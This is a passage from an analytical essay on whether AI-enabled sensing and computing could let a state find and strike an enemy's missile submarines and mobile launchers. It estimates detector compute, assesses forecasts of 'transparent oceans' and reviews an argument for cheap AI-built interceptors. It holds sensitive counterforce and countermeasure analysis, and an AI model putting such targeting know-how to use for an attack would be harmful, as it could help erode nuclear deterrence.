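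Some of the hardware already exists. Erickson counts seven Dongjian-class surveillance ships launched since 2017 to improve China's long-range acoustic detection. China also flies KQ-200 patrol aircraft and is deploying a seabed array that resembles SOSUS, focused on the approaches that enemy submarines would probably use. Graham and Singer point to China's naval exercise with Russia near Vladivostok in August 2025 as a display of the threat. An exercise shows that the two navies can operate the equipment together, but not how well it would find a submarine trying to avoid detection.

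Horowitz also describes two larger Chinese underwater drone designs under test in the South China Sea, each about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. At the 9.3 kilometres an hour assumed in the Dalian study, a drone with that range could travel for about 83 days, compared with 12 and a half for the drone in that study. If the claim is true, endurance is a much smaller obstacle to following a submarine, though the problems of detection and signalling remain.

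Chinese researchers have also tested a magnetometer carried by an aerial drone. Horowitz notes that tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge sensor network, even in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

Erickson expects China's submarine hunting to improve substantially within the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines. Farther out, China has fewer sensors and patrol aircraft, and its navy knows less about local water conditions than the US Navy does. China may also struggle to combine data from arrays, other sensors and intercepts in real time. Erickson lists radar satellites, lasers, wake sensors and seabed arrays among the technologies China is pursuing, but thinks none is likely to shift the balance in the near term.

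That assessment mainly concerns attack submarines near Taiwan, not the American missile submarines that can stay away.

### Allied and American programmes

Britain, Australia and the United States share military technology under the AUKUS pact. In a joint statement in December 2023, their defence ministers announced common AI algorithms for processing sonar-buoy data on P-8A patrol aircraft. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed Atlantic Bastion, a mix of drones, crewed ships, aircraft and sensors to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. These are announced aims, and neither document gives a detection rate. Anti-submarine warfare is one of the listed missions of Australia's Ghost Shark drone, but the drone is much smaller than the Chinese designs, at 12 metres long with a range of 1,600 kilometres. The P-8A software could help soonest, because the aircraft and buoys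 are already in service and crews can compare its results with their own.

On land, the United States has worked since at least 2018 on AI to find mobile missiles. Stewart (2018), in *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, reported for Reuters that the Pentagon wanted to more than triple the budget of one such programme, to $83 million. The research included a pilot project on North Korea, and budget documents mentioned plans to extend it to China, Russia and Iran. The software searched satellite images and other data for signs that a crew was preparing to launch. An early prototype for tracking launchers was already being tested. Stewart told Texas Standard that a prototype had achieved some successes. That could mean anything from finding a parked launcher to following one for days.

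Officials who worked on military AI were cautious. William Roberts, who ran AI work at the agency that analyses American satellite images, said its researchers had made progress in telling whether an image contained a target. The agency had used AI to scan 12 million images the year before. Steven Walker, the director of DARPA, wanted people to keep checking the results "because these systems can be fooled". Some officials thought parts of the missile programme could become usable in the early 2020s.

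The Pentagon has since used AI in a war against Iran, one of the countries in its plans. American forces could not find and destroy all of Iran's launchers in five weeks. The launchers' survival does not reveal how well the 2018 software performs, because an image detector may recognise every launcher in the open and still miss those in tunnels.

### Should Iran's losses worry China?

A CSIS article argues that Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran is a closer guide to an attack on nuclear forces than the Scud hunt, because Israel had much at stake, deep intelligence and years to prepare. It also cites Ukraine's Operation Spider Web as evidence that expensive weapons standing in the open have become easier to reach. In that operation, agents hid small drones in lorries and attacked about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers, at their bases.

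The article estimates how much of China's force would survive an American first strike, using a model based on a 2020 study by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. Even if China filled its new silos with missiles armed and ready, only two or three would survive. If its mobile launchers were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS thinks that is few enough warheads for advocates of missile defence to hope to intercept.

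Iran's experience supports these numbers less than the article's framing suggests, because the odds of finding a launcher come from Wu's study and not from the Iranian campaign. The result also depends on American sensors continuing to improve. The calculation describes a badly weakened deterrent, but its 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would still devastate American cities.

CSIS raises the main practical objections itself. The United States could not count on air superiority over China, and without it drones and aircraft cannot wait above a valley for a launcher to appear. Conventional cruise missiles lack the range to hit silo fields deep inland, and the United States might already have fired many of them earlier in a war. A nuclear attack would use too many warheads if the United States kept half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. CSIS concludes that limiting the damage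 from Chinese retaliation remains very difficult.

The 2026 war strengthens those objections. Two advanced air forces had command of the air and bombed Iran for five weeks, but about half of its launchers remained intact. Iran is about a sixth the size of China and a tenth the size of Russia. Sealing tunnels worked only for a time. An attacker with nuclear weapons could damage the entrances more and would need to keep them closed only until it could strike again, but it would have to close all of them before the first crew drove out.

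Two differences favour an attacker. China has 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, far fewer than Iran's estimated 470, and they are larger and heavier than a Scud, so they can use fewer roads and hiding places. An American president who feared a nuclear attack would also accept losses and risks that air commanders in Iran avoided. These differences make partial success more likely, but the attacker would still have to find nearly all the launchers within minutes.

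Other governments can study the campaign too. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that North Korea will build or use many smaller bunkers in place of a few large ones, deploy more decoys and add launchers. North Korea may also send its missiles into the field earlier in a crisis, or whenever American forces build up nearby. Early dispersal would make the launchers harder to destroy, but the United States or South Korea could mistake it for preparation to attack.

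## Whether sensors, data fusion or computing power is the limit

Analysts cannot tell from the wars against Iran which part of the attackers' system limited them, because the attackers used satellites, aircraft, spies and software together. Computing power is the easiest part to assess separately, because analysts can estimate how many operations it takes to train a recognition model and run it on images of a whole country, and compare that with what large AI developers already use.

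### How much computing it takes to train a detector

Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and the computing behind them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives this formula:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of passes through the data

A forward pass is the network's calculation for one example, such as one image. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on one example takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, although some papers count it as one.

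ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015, needs about 8 billion FLOP for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers often train it on 1.28 million labelled photographs and go through the whole set 90 times:

8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI suggests assuming 40% of peak speed for networks other than language models. At that rate (about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), one H100 could train the network in roughly two hours. Fetter and Sankaran cite a similar time for AlexNet, an older network, on the same number of images and passes. Earlier hardware would have needed at least six days.

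When a paper gives only the number of chips and the training time, analysts estimate the computing used by multiplying the two by the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. *FLORO* (2026), which describes a satellite model for ecology, reports that TerraMind-L, a model of comparable size, took 7,680 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) instead assumes that A100s run at their full peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would raise the estimate to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

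*TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 2 billion weights, trained on the yearly satellite records of about 14 billion places, each 10 metres across. The paper's formula implies that training took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. *DINOv3* reports that Meta's satellite model has 7 billion weights and trained for 118,000 steps. If each step used 4,000 images, each divided into 1,000 patches, training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

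Sonar classifiers can be far smaller. Training the standard image network for 100 passes over spectrograms of the 56,000 three-second clips in DeepShip would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A navy with a million hours of recordings, equal to one sensor listening for 114 years, could train the same network on them for ten passes in about eight days on one chip.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
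|---|---|---|
| Sonar classifier trained on DeepShip | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours |
| FLORO | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 days |
| TerraMind-L | 3 × 10²¹ | 100 days |
| TESSERA v2, largest model | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 months |
| DINOv3, satellite model | about 2 × 10²² | 1.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years |

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. It used about 25,000 times as much compute as Meta's satellite model. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 would use several times 10²⁷ FLOP.

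Specialised models rarely come close to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models above that level, nearly all of them language models, with a few video generators. A search of audio generation, biology and game-playing models found none. That search covered only publicly disclosed models, so a secret military model could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Searching a country

At 1-metre resolution, one million square kilometres contains 10¹² pixels, which make about 20 million tiles for the standard network. Running it once on every tile takes:

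20 million × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

One H100 could finish the search in about seven minutes. If the tiles overlapped by half in each direction, so that a launcher on the edge of one tile appeared whole in another, it would take about 27 minutes.

An attacker might want sharper images or a larger model. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) describes a large image model that needs 912 billion FLOP for a scene of 256 by 256 pixels, nearly 90 times as much per pixel as the standard network. The table shows how much computing power each choice would need, ending with the number of chips required to search all of China every ten seconds.

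| Model and resolution | One million km² on one H100 | H100s to search China every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, 1 m | 7 minutes | 380 |
| Standard network, 0.25 m | 1.8 hours | 6,100 |
| Large model, 1 m | 10 hours | 33,000 |
| Large model, 0.25 m | 6.4 days | 530,000 |

The last search would take three-quarters of the computing power of the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. An attacker could therefore run short of computing in principle, but no existing or planned group of satellites could supply the images for that search. The 21 radar satellites in the 2007 American study could have imaged at most 7.6 million square kilometres of China a day at 1-metre resolution. One H100 running the standard network could search a day's images in about 50 minutes, and roughly three running the large model could keep up with them.

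Developers can also reduce the computing a model needs by training a smaller one to copy its output, a method called distillation. Ball and colleagues calculate that running their 2-billion-weight model once over all the Earth's land would take about 100 years on one H100 chip. Their much smaller distilled models would take between two weeks and two years. The largest of these scored 0.593 on the group's combined measure, compared with 0.608 for the original.

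Sonar takes even less computing. If an array listens in 100 directions and the standard network classifies the sound from each one every three seconds, that takes about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. One H100 could therefore serve about 1,500 arrays. A 2023 smartphone processor could, in theory, handle about 60.

### Costs that the simple estimate leaves out

A radar satellite records echoes, and a processor must combine thousands of them to form an image. Fast methods take very roughly 1,000 FLOP per pixel, or 10¹⁵ FLOP for a million square kilometres. The slowest method adds up every pulse separately for every pixel. With 10,000 pulses and 20 operations for each, it would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the same area, slightly more than running the standard network on the image afterwards.

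Where the computing happens can matter more than how much it costs. Fetter and Sankaran note that space radar needs either a very fast link to the ground or a powerful computer on board. To run the standard network, a satellite that scanned 10,000 square kilometres every ten seconds at 1-metre resolution would need a little under half of an H100's practical speed. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. That would be a heavy load for an 85-kilogram satellite, but the large radars in the 2007 study would have transmitted at about 10 kilowatts.

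Submarine hunters also need to calculate how sound travels through the local water. Suppose a program traces 1,000 sound paths in each of 360 directions, with 10,000 steps per path and 100 operations per step. Doing this for 10,000 sensor positions would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. An H100 would finish in nine seconds, or in 15 minutes if the program ran at only 1% of the chip's practical speed. A navy would have to repeat the calculation as the water changed, using fresh measurements of temperature and salinity, which would be harder to get than chips.

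Generating synthetic training data takes more computation than training the standard network. If an image generator used 10¹⁴ FLOP for each picture, a million pictures would take 10²⁰ FLOP, about 30 times as much. One H100 could still produce them in three days.

Repeated experiments probably add the most to the computing total. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* converts all its computing into equivalent hours on a consumer graphics chip. One training run took 3.9 of these hours and the whole study took 10,056, about 2,600 times as many. If Meta had used computing in the same proportion to develop its satellite model, the total would have been about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's training run.

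Developers of large models usually avoid this by experimenting on small ones. Ball and colleagues trained 395 test models before their final one, and the largest test model had 278 million weights. Even if all 395 had been that large and had each trained on as much data as any model in the study, they would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP in total. Language-model developers also spend heavily on experiments, so Grok 4's figure is an underestimate too. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

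### What a tenfold increase would change

To compare the three possible limits, suppose an attacker had ten times as much of one and the same amount of everything else. For data fusion, this would mean ten times the communications capacity and labelled data, because a fusion program needs reports that arrive quickly and detectors that rarely confuse one object with another.

The table applies this to four cases from earlier sections. The submarine cases are Stefanick's campaign by ten attack submarines against five missile submarines, and a tracker that has to choose among possible sequences of contacts. The launcher cases are the 21-satellite constellation and the detector searching for 100 launchers among a million vehicles. The table is based on the generous assumption that ten times as much labelled data would cut false alarms tenfold.

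| Ten times as much | Submarines | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Chance of finding all five within 30 days rises from 0.8% to 96%, and within a week from 0.001% to 14% | Satellites can image a given place 96% of the time, up from 28% |
| Communications and labelled data | Time for a 95% chance of finding each boat, including checks of false contacts, falls from 280 days to 196 | False reports fall from 1,000 to 100, and the time one analyst needs to check all reports falls from 22 minutes to 4 |
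| Computing power | Tracker can compare all sequences over about 11 looks instead of 10 | One chip searches a million km² in 40 seconds instead of 7 minutes |

At sea, adding sensors would help most. A tenfold increase in attack submarines would require 100, twice as many as the United States has, so the extra sensors would have to be drones or seabed arrays. Making each sonar ten times as sensitive would help less, because its range would only about triple if sound spreads spherically. American missile submarines would remain hard to find in either case. If 100 searchers could detect one only within 1.8 kilometres, they would still need almost a year to sweep an area equal to the 30 million square kilometres where it might be.

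Better labelled data would help more once a navy had a contact to follow. In the earlier example of a submarine missing for 12 hours, there is about a 2% chance that the area the submarine could have reached contains no false contacts. Cutting false contacts tenfold would raise that chance to about 68%, which could keep a tracker from failing when false alarms are dense. Ten times the communications capacity would do little by itself, because sending raw sound from an array takes about 240,000 times as much capacity as sending one short contact report a minute.

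On land, sensors and identification are closer in importance. In a large country, sensors are the first limit. With only 21 satellites, an average of 72 of 100 launchers would be out of view at any moment, and no amount of labelled data would help find those. Ten times as many satellites would still leave only about a 2.5% chance of having all 100 in view at once, assuming the launchers are independent, and trees, tunnels and disguises would still hide some of them. In a small, heavily watched country such as North Korea, the harder problem may be telling which vehicles are launchers and which tunnels they are in.

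Ten times the computing power helps an attacker who has only one chip, but it helps little if the attacker already has enough chips to finish the search in ten seconds. Cutting the search to one second saves nine seconds, in which a launcher drives only 100 metres.

The best counterexample is the near-ideal radar processing in the 2007 study, which raised the share of time that 21 satellites could detect a slow launcher from at most 7% to about 64%. Some of that improvement might require more computing on the satellite. The improvement would help an attacker far more than saving a few seconds, but an attacker can make it only once.

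### Why computing cannot restore a lost signal

A detector can use only the information in its data. If a launcher and a tanker lorry produce exactly the same pixels, every program must give the same answer for both, however large it is. Information theory extends this to noisy data. Let *X* be whether a submarine is present, *Y* the sonar recording, and *Z* anything that a program calculates from the recording. Then:

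I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can make the evidence in a recording easier to use, but it cannot add evidence about that submarine. A generative model can fill in a blurred image with realistic detail, but that detail comes from the model's training images and may not match the actual vehicle.

The same limit applies to the ideal sonar detector described earlier. For each recording, it calculates how much more likely the sound would be with a submarine present than without one, and reports a submarine when this ratio is high enough. If the signal is as strong as the usual variation in the noise, the detector's recall is about 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Raising recall to 99% at the same false-positive rate would take about 29 times as many independent measurements, from more sensors or longer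 listening.

Real detectors are worse than this, so computing can still help them. For example, a navy that doesn't know the exact form of the sound it is looking for might, with enough computing, test each recording against a million possible forms. But it would then have to raise the threshold for each test to keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, and would need up to 3.7 decibels more signal to reach 99% recall. This may still work better than a crude detector that measures only loudness, but it doesn't help if the signal is 20 decibels too weak.

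In sonar, more computing power has evidently not been enough to make up for the weaker signal from quieter submarines. Fetter and Sankaran note that the number of transistors on a chip has grown about a millionfold in 40 years. Submarines became quieter over much of the same period, and Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar and signal processing.

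### The case for large general models

These estimates may be for the wrong kind of model. A detector examines only pixels or sound, but analysts in the Cold War hunts also combined information from tapped naval cables, intercepted radio messages and years of notes about patrols and launch sites. A large general model could do this kind of work with every source a government has, including spies' reports, fuel deliveries, road closures, weather and satellite images. It could keep reassessing thousands of possible explanations and recommend where to send the next drone.

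This could improve a search without new sensors. Suppose the model narrowed the search for 100 launchers from a million vehicles to 10,000, and 90 of the launchers were among them. A detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would then report 89 launchers and about ten other vehicles. Its precision would be 90%, compared with 9% if it searched all million vehicles, but the attacker would miss 11 launchers instead of one.

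The gain at sea could be just as large. If intelligence narrowed each missile submarine's patrol zone from 600,000 square kilometres to 60,000, the random-search formula implies that the chance of finding it would rise as much as if the searching navy had ten times as many attack submarines. A navy that could read its enemy's patrol orders might need few searchers.

General models could also help build the specialised ones. They could write and test new processing methods, including ones that bring a radar closer to its theoretical limit, and design simulations of launchers and decoys where real images are scarce. Artificial data improved a classifier in the Chinese torpedo study, and a model that represented vehicles, terrain and radar more accurately might produce more useful examples.

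Such work could use far more computing than an image detector. A language model uses about two FLOP per weight for each token, or word fragment. A model with 100 billion active weights that processed 10,000 tokens about each of a million vehicles every minute would need about 83,000 H100s, or 12% of the largest known data centre. Text generation often uses chips inefficiently, so the real number could be higher. Computing power could be a serious limit for an attacker who wanted several such models to check one another, or longer reasoning about each vehicle.

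The attacker could avoid most of this computation by running a small detector first. If it flagged 1,100 vehicles and the large model ran only on those, about 90 H100s would be enough, but any launcher the detector missed would never reach the large model. The attacker might not have to train the large model either. Grok-3 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

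Some evidence supports parts of this case. The American Maven system combined many kinds of intelligence in the war against Iran. Fetter and Sankaran describe the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which the US military tested AI that looks for patterns across many indicators, such as early signs of troops massing at a border. Neither example shows what share of hidden launchers or submarines data fusion found. No public test appears to have measured that for a general model with access to secret sources.

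Research on satellite models suggests that specialised data will still matter. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* that AI systems for captioning, search and reasoning depend on good specialised encoders, which turn images or other data into a form the rest of the system can use. At MITRE, an American research organisation, they assembled more than a million satellite scenes containing over a quadrillion pixels. Enlarging their models from 86 million to 1.8 billion weights barely improved them. Adding more images kept helping, though by less each time. One pass of the largest model over every pixel would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

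Ball and colleagues found more benefit from size. Their models' combined score rose from 0.572 to 0.608 as size increased from 500 million to 2 billion weights. The two results are compatible because Ball and colleagues recommend increasing data along with model size. By their fitted rule, the best use of ten times the computing power is to train a model about 2.3 times as large on about 4.3 times as much data. An attacker with ten times the chips but no new images could not follow that rule.

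Neither study involved searching for launchers. Ball and colleagues used images with pixels 10 metres across, so an 18-metre launcher would span about two pixels, and they tested tasks such as mapping crops and land cover. The MITRE images were sharp enough to show a launcher, but their labels covered 37 kinds of object taken from public maps. A large model might help more with finding a rare, disguised vehicle than with identifying a field or a building.

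Fusion also depends on knowing how reliable each source is. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it a nearly vertical view of several missiles, it was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Suppose a fusion program started with even odds and received two independent reports, each listing 90% confidence when the true figure was 25%. It would calculate a 99% chance that the target was real, instead of the correct 10%. A larger model might detect the conflict with other evidence, but it would first need tests on similar cases to learn when the detector is unreliable.

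General models would probably help more with tracking mobile launchers than submarines. A launcher needs roads, fuel, guards and hiding places, and each can leave some record. A missile submarine needs little outside support once it leaves port, and it can receive orders without replying. If its patrol area stays secret and its sound is lost in background noise, a data fusion program has almost nothing to combine.

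### How secure the ranking is

For quiet missile submarines in the open ocean, sensors are clearly the main limit. A secret military model would be limited by the same loss of signal as a public one. This is less certain for noisy submarines in small seas, where sensors may detect them often enough that tracking them and ruling out false contacts become the harder problems. A secret sensor that detected wakes or some other faint trace could also change which limit matters most, regardless of the model's size.

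For launchers in a large country, sensors are the main limit and data fusion is a close second. Fusion could become the main limit as satellites become cheaper, or in a long war, when an attacker would see more of the defender's real tactics. Software often needs that experience. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile-defence system needed eleven software changes before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight. Faster chips would not have revealed in advance how those missiles would behave.

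Computing power is the least important of the three limits for specialised detectors, and this ranking can hold even if the estimates are far off. Epoch AI says its most speculative figures could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, but training Grok 4 took about 25,000 times as much compute as training Meta's model, the largest satellite model in the table. A secret detector trained with 1,000 times as much compute as Meta's would still need only about 4% of what Grok 4 used.

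It is much less certain what limits general models. Public studies cannot show how well one would work with a government's intercepts and image archives, or how much computing it would need to reason about them. Governments may also have the labelled data that public researchers lack, in which case computing would matter more to them than the public studies suggest.

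## Expert forecasts, and the argument that AI research will make sensors cheap

The submarines that navies are building now will still be in service in the 2050s. Nobody can test them against sensors that do not exist yet, so governments have to rely partly on expert forecasts.

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth" (Lin, 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*). In 2026, two advanced air forces still could not do that over Iran. In the 1980s, the physicist Richard Garwin underestimated the US Navy's ability to trail Soviet submarines. Forecasts are more useful when forecasters explain how they reached them, because others can then check the steps.

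### Transparent oceans by the 2050s, or by the 2030s

The Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) gives an 80% chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s. Its nine authors, led by Roger Bradbury, met four other specialists for two days in May 2019. They listed ten factors that could affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication, ocean geography and the methods submarines use to avoid detection. They gave each an initial probability of 50% and then added two kinds of evidence:

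1. They judged how strongly one factor would influence another. For example, they thought that good enough batteries would make good enough underwater drones 75% likely. All 13 of these judgements were either 75% or 90%.
2. They drew 29 opinions from 16 publications and weighted each by the reliability of its source.

A program called Intelfuze combined these numbers using subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each estimate is.

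| Case | Chance of transparent oceans | Program's certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All ten factors included | 80% | 79% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in avoiding detection | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

The study includes all its inputs, so its weaknesses are easy to find. Twelve of the 13 judgements push the result towards transparency. One think-tank report from 2015 supplied eight of the 29 opinions, and another from 2016 supplied five. The opinion that new sensors are 90% likely to detect quiet submarines is based partly on a paper about finding sharks from DNA in seawater. One author came from the company whose website the study cites for the software.

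The model's structure matters as much as its inputs, because the model assumes that each advance raises the odds, while a working sensor network might need nearly all of them. If eight advances were all necessary and each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of getting all eight would be 0.9^8, or 43%. Progress on one would probably come with progress on the others, which would raise that figure.

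The study defines a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large objects. This definition sets no limit on false alarms and does not require anyone to track every submarine at once, so the 80% is not the chance of a successful disarming strike. Bradbury later went further and wrote that the submarine era would probably end in the 2050s. Other experts disagree. The naval scholar Norman Friedman concluded in an earlier report for the same university project that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable, and Sanchez considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades.

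David Stupples, the engineering professor who wrote the City St George's article on undersea cables and uncrewed vessels, gives the earliest date. Stupples expects that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as the skies became to radar in the last century. The article gives no probability or calculation. Its best practical example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel that tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. This involved following a submarine, which is easier than finding one in an ocean. Stupples also suggests that quantum magnetometers could detect a hull tens of kilometres away, but Fetter and Sankaran put the theoretical limit at about 10 kilometres.

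### Disagreement at the RAND workshops

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, who considered how AI might affect nuclear risks by 2040.

At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed, including a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another cannot recognise. This group argued that most machine-learning methods can inherently be fooled this way, so states could use such tricks to hide their launchers. At the third workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

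The workshops produced no probabilities, and AI has changed greatly since 2017, so they are mainly useful for showing what the experts disagreed about. Both groups expected AI to become much better at recognising targets, but they disagreed about whether it could recognise them when an enemy was trying to fool it.

### The argument from cheap engineering

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a forecast about prices. The argument has five steps:

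1. By the mid-2030s, AI does most of the intellectual work in engineering, including design, software and documentation.
2. This work accounts for most of the cost of aerospace products, so satellites and interceptors become about ten times cheaper.
3. A country with a large AI lead gets these lower prices while its rivals still pay the old ones.
4. That country builds radar and lidar constellations, underwater drones and missile defences all at once.
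5. The sensors find most of the enemy's submarines and launchers, and the interceptors stop the missiles that survive.

The last step means the attacker no longer has to find 99.9% of its targets. It also makes the argument depend on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm its enemy's missile defence by building more missiles. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 and the missile's stays the same, the defender gains the advantage.

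Two readers commented below the article, and one called it "obviously incorrect" without giving a reason. The objections that follow are inferences from Pimpale's own figures and caveats and from the physics of detection, not a published rebuttal.

The first objection is that a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, while the argument predicts a tenfold one. The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough. Pimpale's longer version, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives each current American interceptor a 55% chance of success, so four would stop a warhead about 96% of the time (1 − 0.45^4).

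| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Four per warhead, one warhead | Four per warhead, three warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |

After a tenfold price cut, countering a $1 million missile with three warheads would still cost $12 million. But the attacker would need interceptors only for missiles that survived the first strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of the missiles, interceptors would cost an average of $600,000 per missile the target had built. The cost-exchange argument can therefore work only if the sensors have already found nearly all the missiles.

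### Would hardware become ten times cheaper?

The first step of the argument looks the most likely to hold. Pimpale expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, and today's leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mechanical and electrical design may take longer to automate.

The evidence for the second step comes from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as legal and finance work account for 21% to 22%. The other 31% to 51% is the cost of revenue, which includes building and launching rockets. If AI eliminated a share *p* of the total cost, the product would become cheaper by a factor of:

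1 / (1 − *p*)

Eliminating all research and overhead costs would make the companies' products only two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction requires *p* to be 90%, so the remaining costs would also have to fall by 68% to 80%.

Pimpale replies that these remaining costs include engineers' salaries and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over few units. This is a good reason to expect further savings, but mass production would bring many of them without AI.

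Pimpale's estimate for ground-based interceptors has a similar problem. Pimpale predicts that the price will fall from $70 million to about $3 million, a 23-fold reduction, but also thinks that a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of the current price. AI would therefore account for only about a sixfold reduction. Each interceptor now has its own $21 million silo, which AI would not make much cheaper. With the silo included, the price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. The reduction would be larger if several interceptors shared a launch site.

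### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

Pimpale also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors, each weighing about a tonne, in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads.

| | At existing prices | Pimpale's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $160 billion, at $1,600 per kilogram | $10 billion, at $100 per kilogram |
| Manufacture | $88–147 billion, from a 1988 estimate adjusted for inflation | $10 billion, at $100,000 each |
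| Total | about $250–310 billion | $20 billion |

Reusable rockets, which do not depend on an AI lead, would provide nearly half of the benefit or more. Even the higher total is less than half of annual US defence spending, although neither total includes replacements or operating costs.

The system is weakest against many missiles launched from one place, because only a few interceptors are close enough to reach them. Pimpale estimates that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit and stopping ten takes 100,000. At the forecast prices, each extra missile on a submarine would force the attacker to spend another $2 billion. A Russian submarine carries 16 missiles, so stopping them all would take 160,000 interceptors. The number could be lower, because a submarine fires about one missile a minute and more interceptors would come into range during the salvo. Even so, the cost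 comparison strongly favours the submarine.

Ground-based interceptors would do better if each carried many small kill vehicles, the parts that collide with warheads. Pimpale thinks such a system could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each attempt had a 55% chance of success, about ten kill vehicles per warhead would give a 90% chance of stopping all 320 warheads. With 20 kill vehicles on each interceptor, that would take 160 interceptors and cost about $480 million, excluding launch sites. But if each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not tell from real warheads, the defence would need ten times as many interceptors.

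Factories would also have to make 55 to 90 orbital interceptors a day to finish construction in the three to five years Pimpale expects. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly every day or two. Pimpale considers mass production the greatest technical uncertainty, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from experience on the factory floor and nobody has written it down for an AI to learn. AI also cannot design faster than people can build prototypes and run experiments.

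### Whether the target's costs would fall too

If both countries' prices fell tenfold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, which is still a ten-to-one ratio. The attacker therefore has to keep its lead until it has built and deployed its new weapons. Pimpale estimates that the American lead over China is about seven months and that building a disarming capability would take two to five years. By those estimates, China would have equally good design tools before the United States had finished.

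Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may guard their secrets more closely. A growing lead is more plausible over Russia, which has no major AI industry and might have to use models several years old.

Many countermeasures are also cheap without advanced AI. Pimpale suggests that a country could, within months, cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and fabric to block cameras. The attacker might then use satellites with lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh. The target could reply by sealing the tunnels or driving electric launchers through them. Each reply would cost more than the last, and launchers that once used ordinary roads would end up in an expensive fixed network. Pimpale's argument is persuasive here because the attacker could gain a great deal without finding every launcher.

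### What cheaper sensors still could not detect

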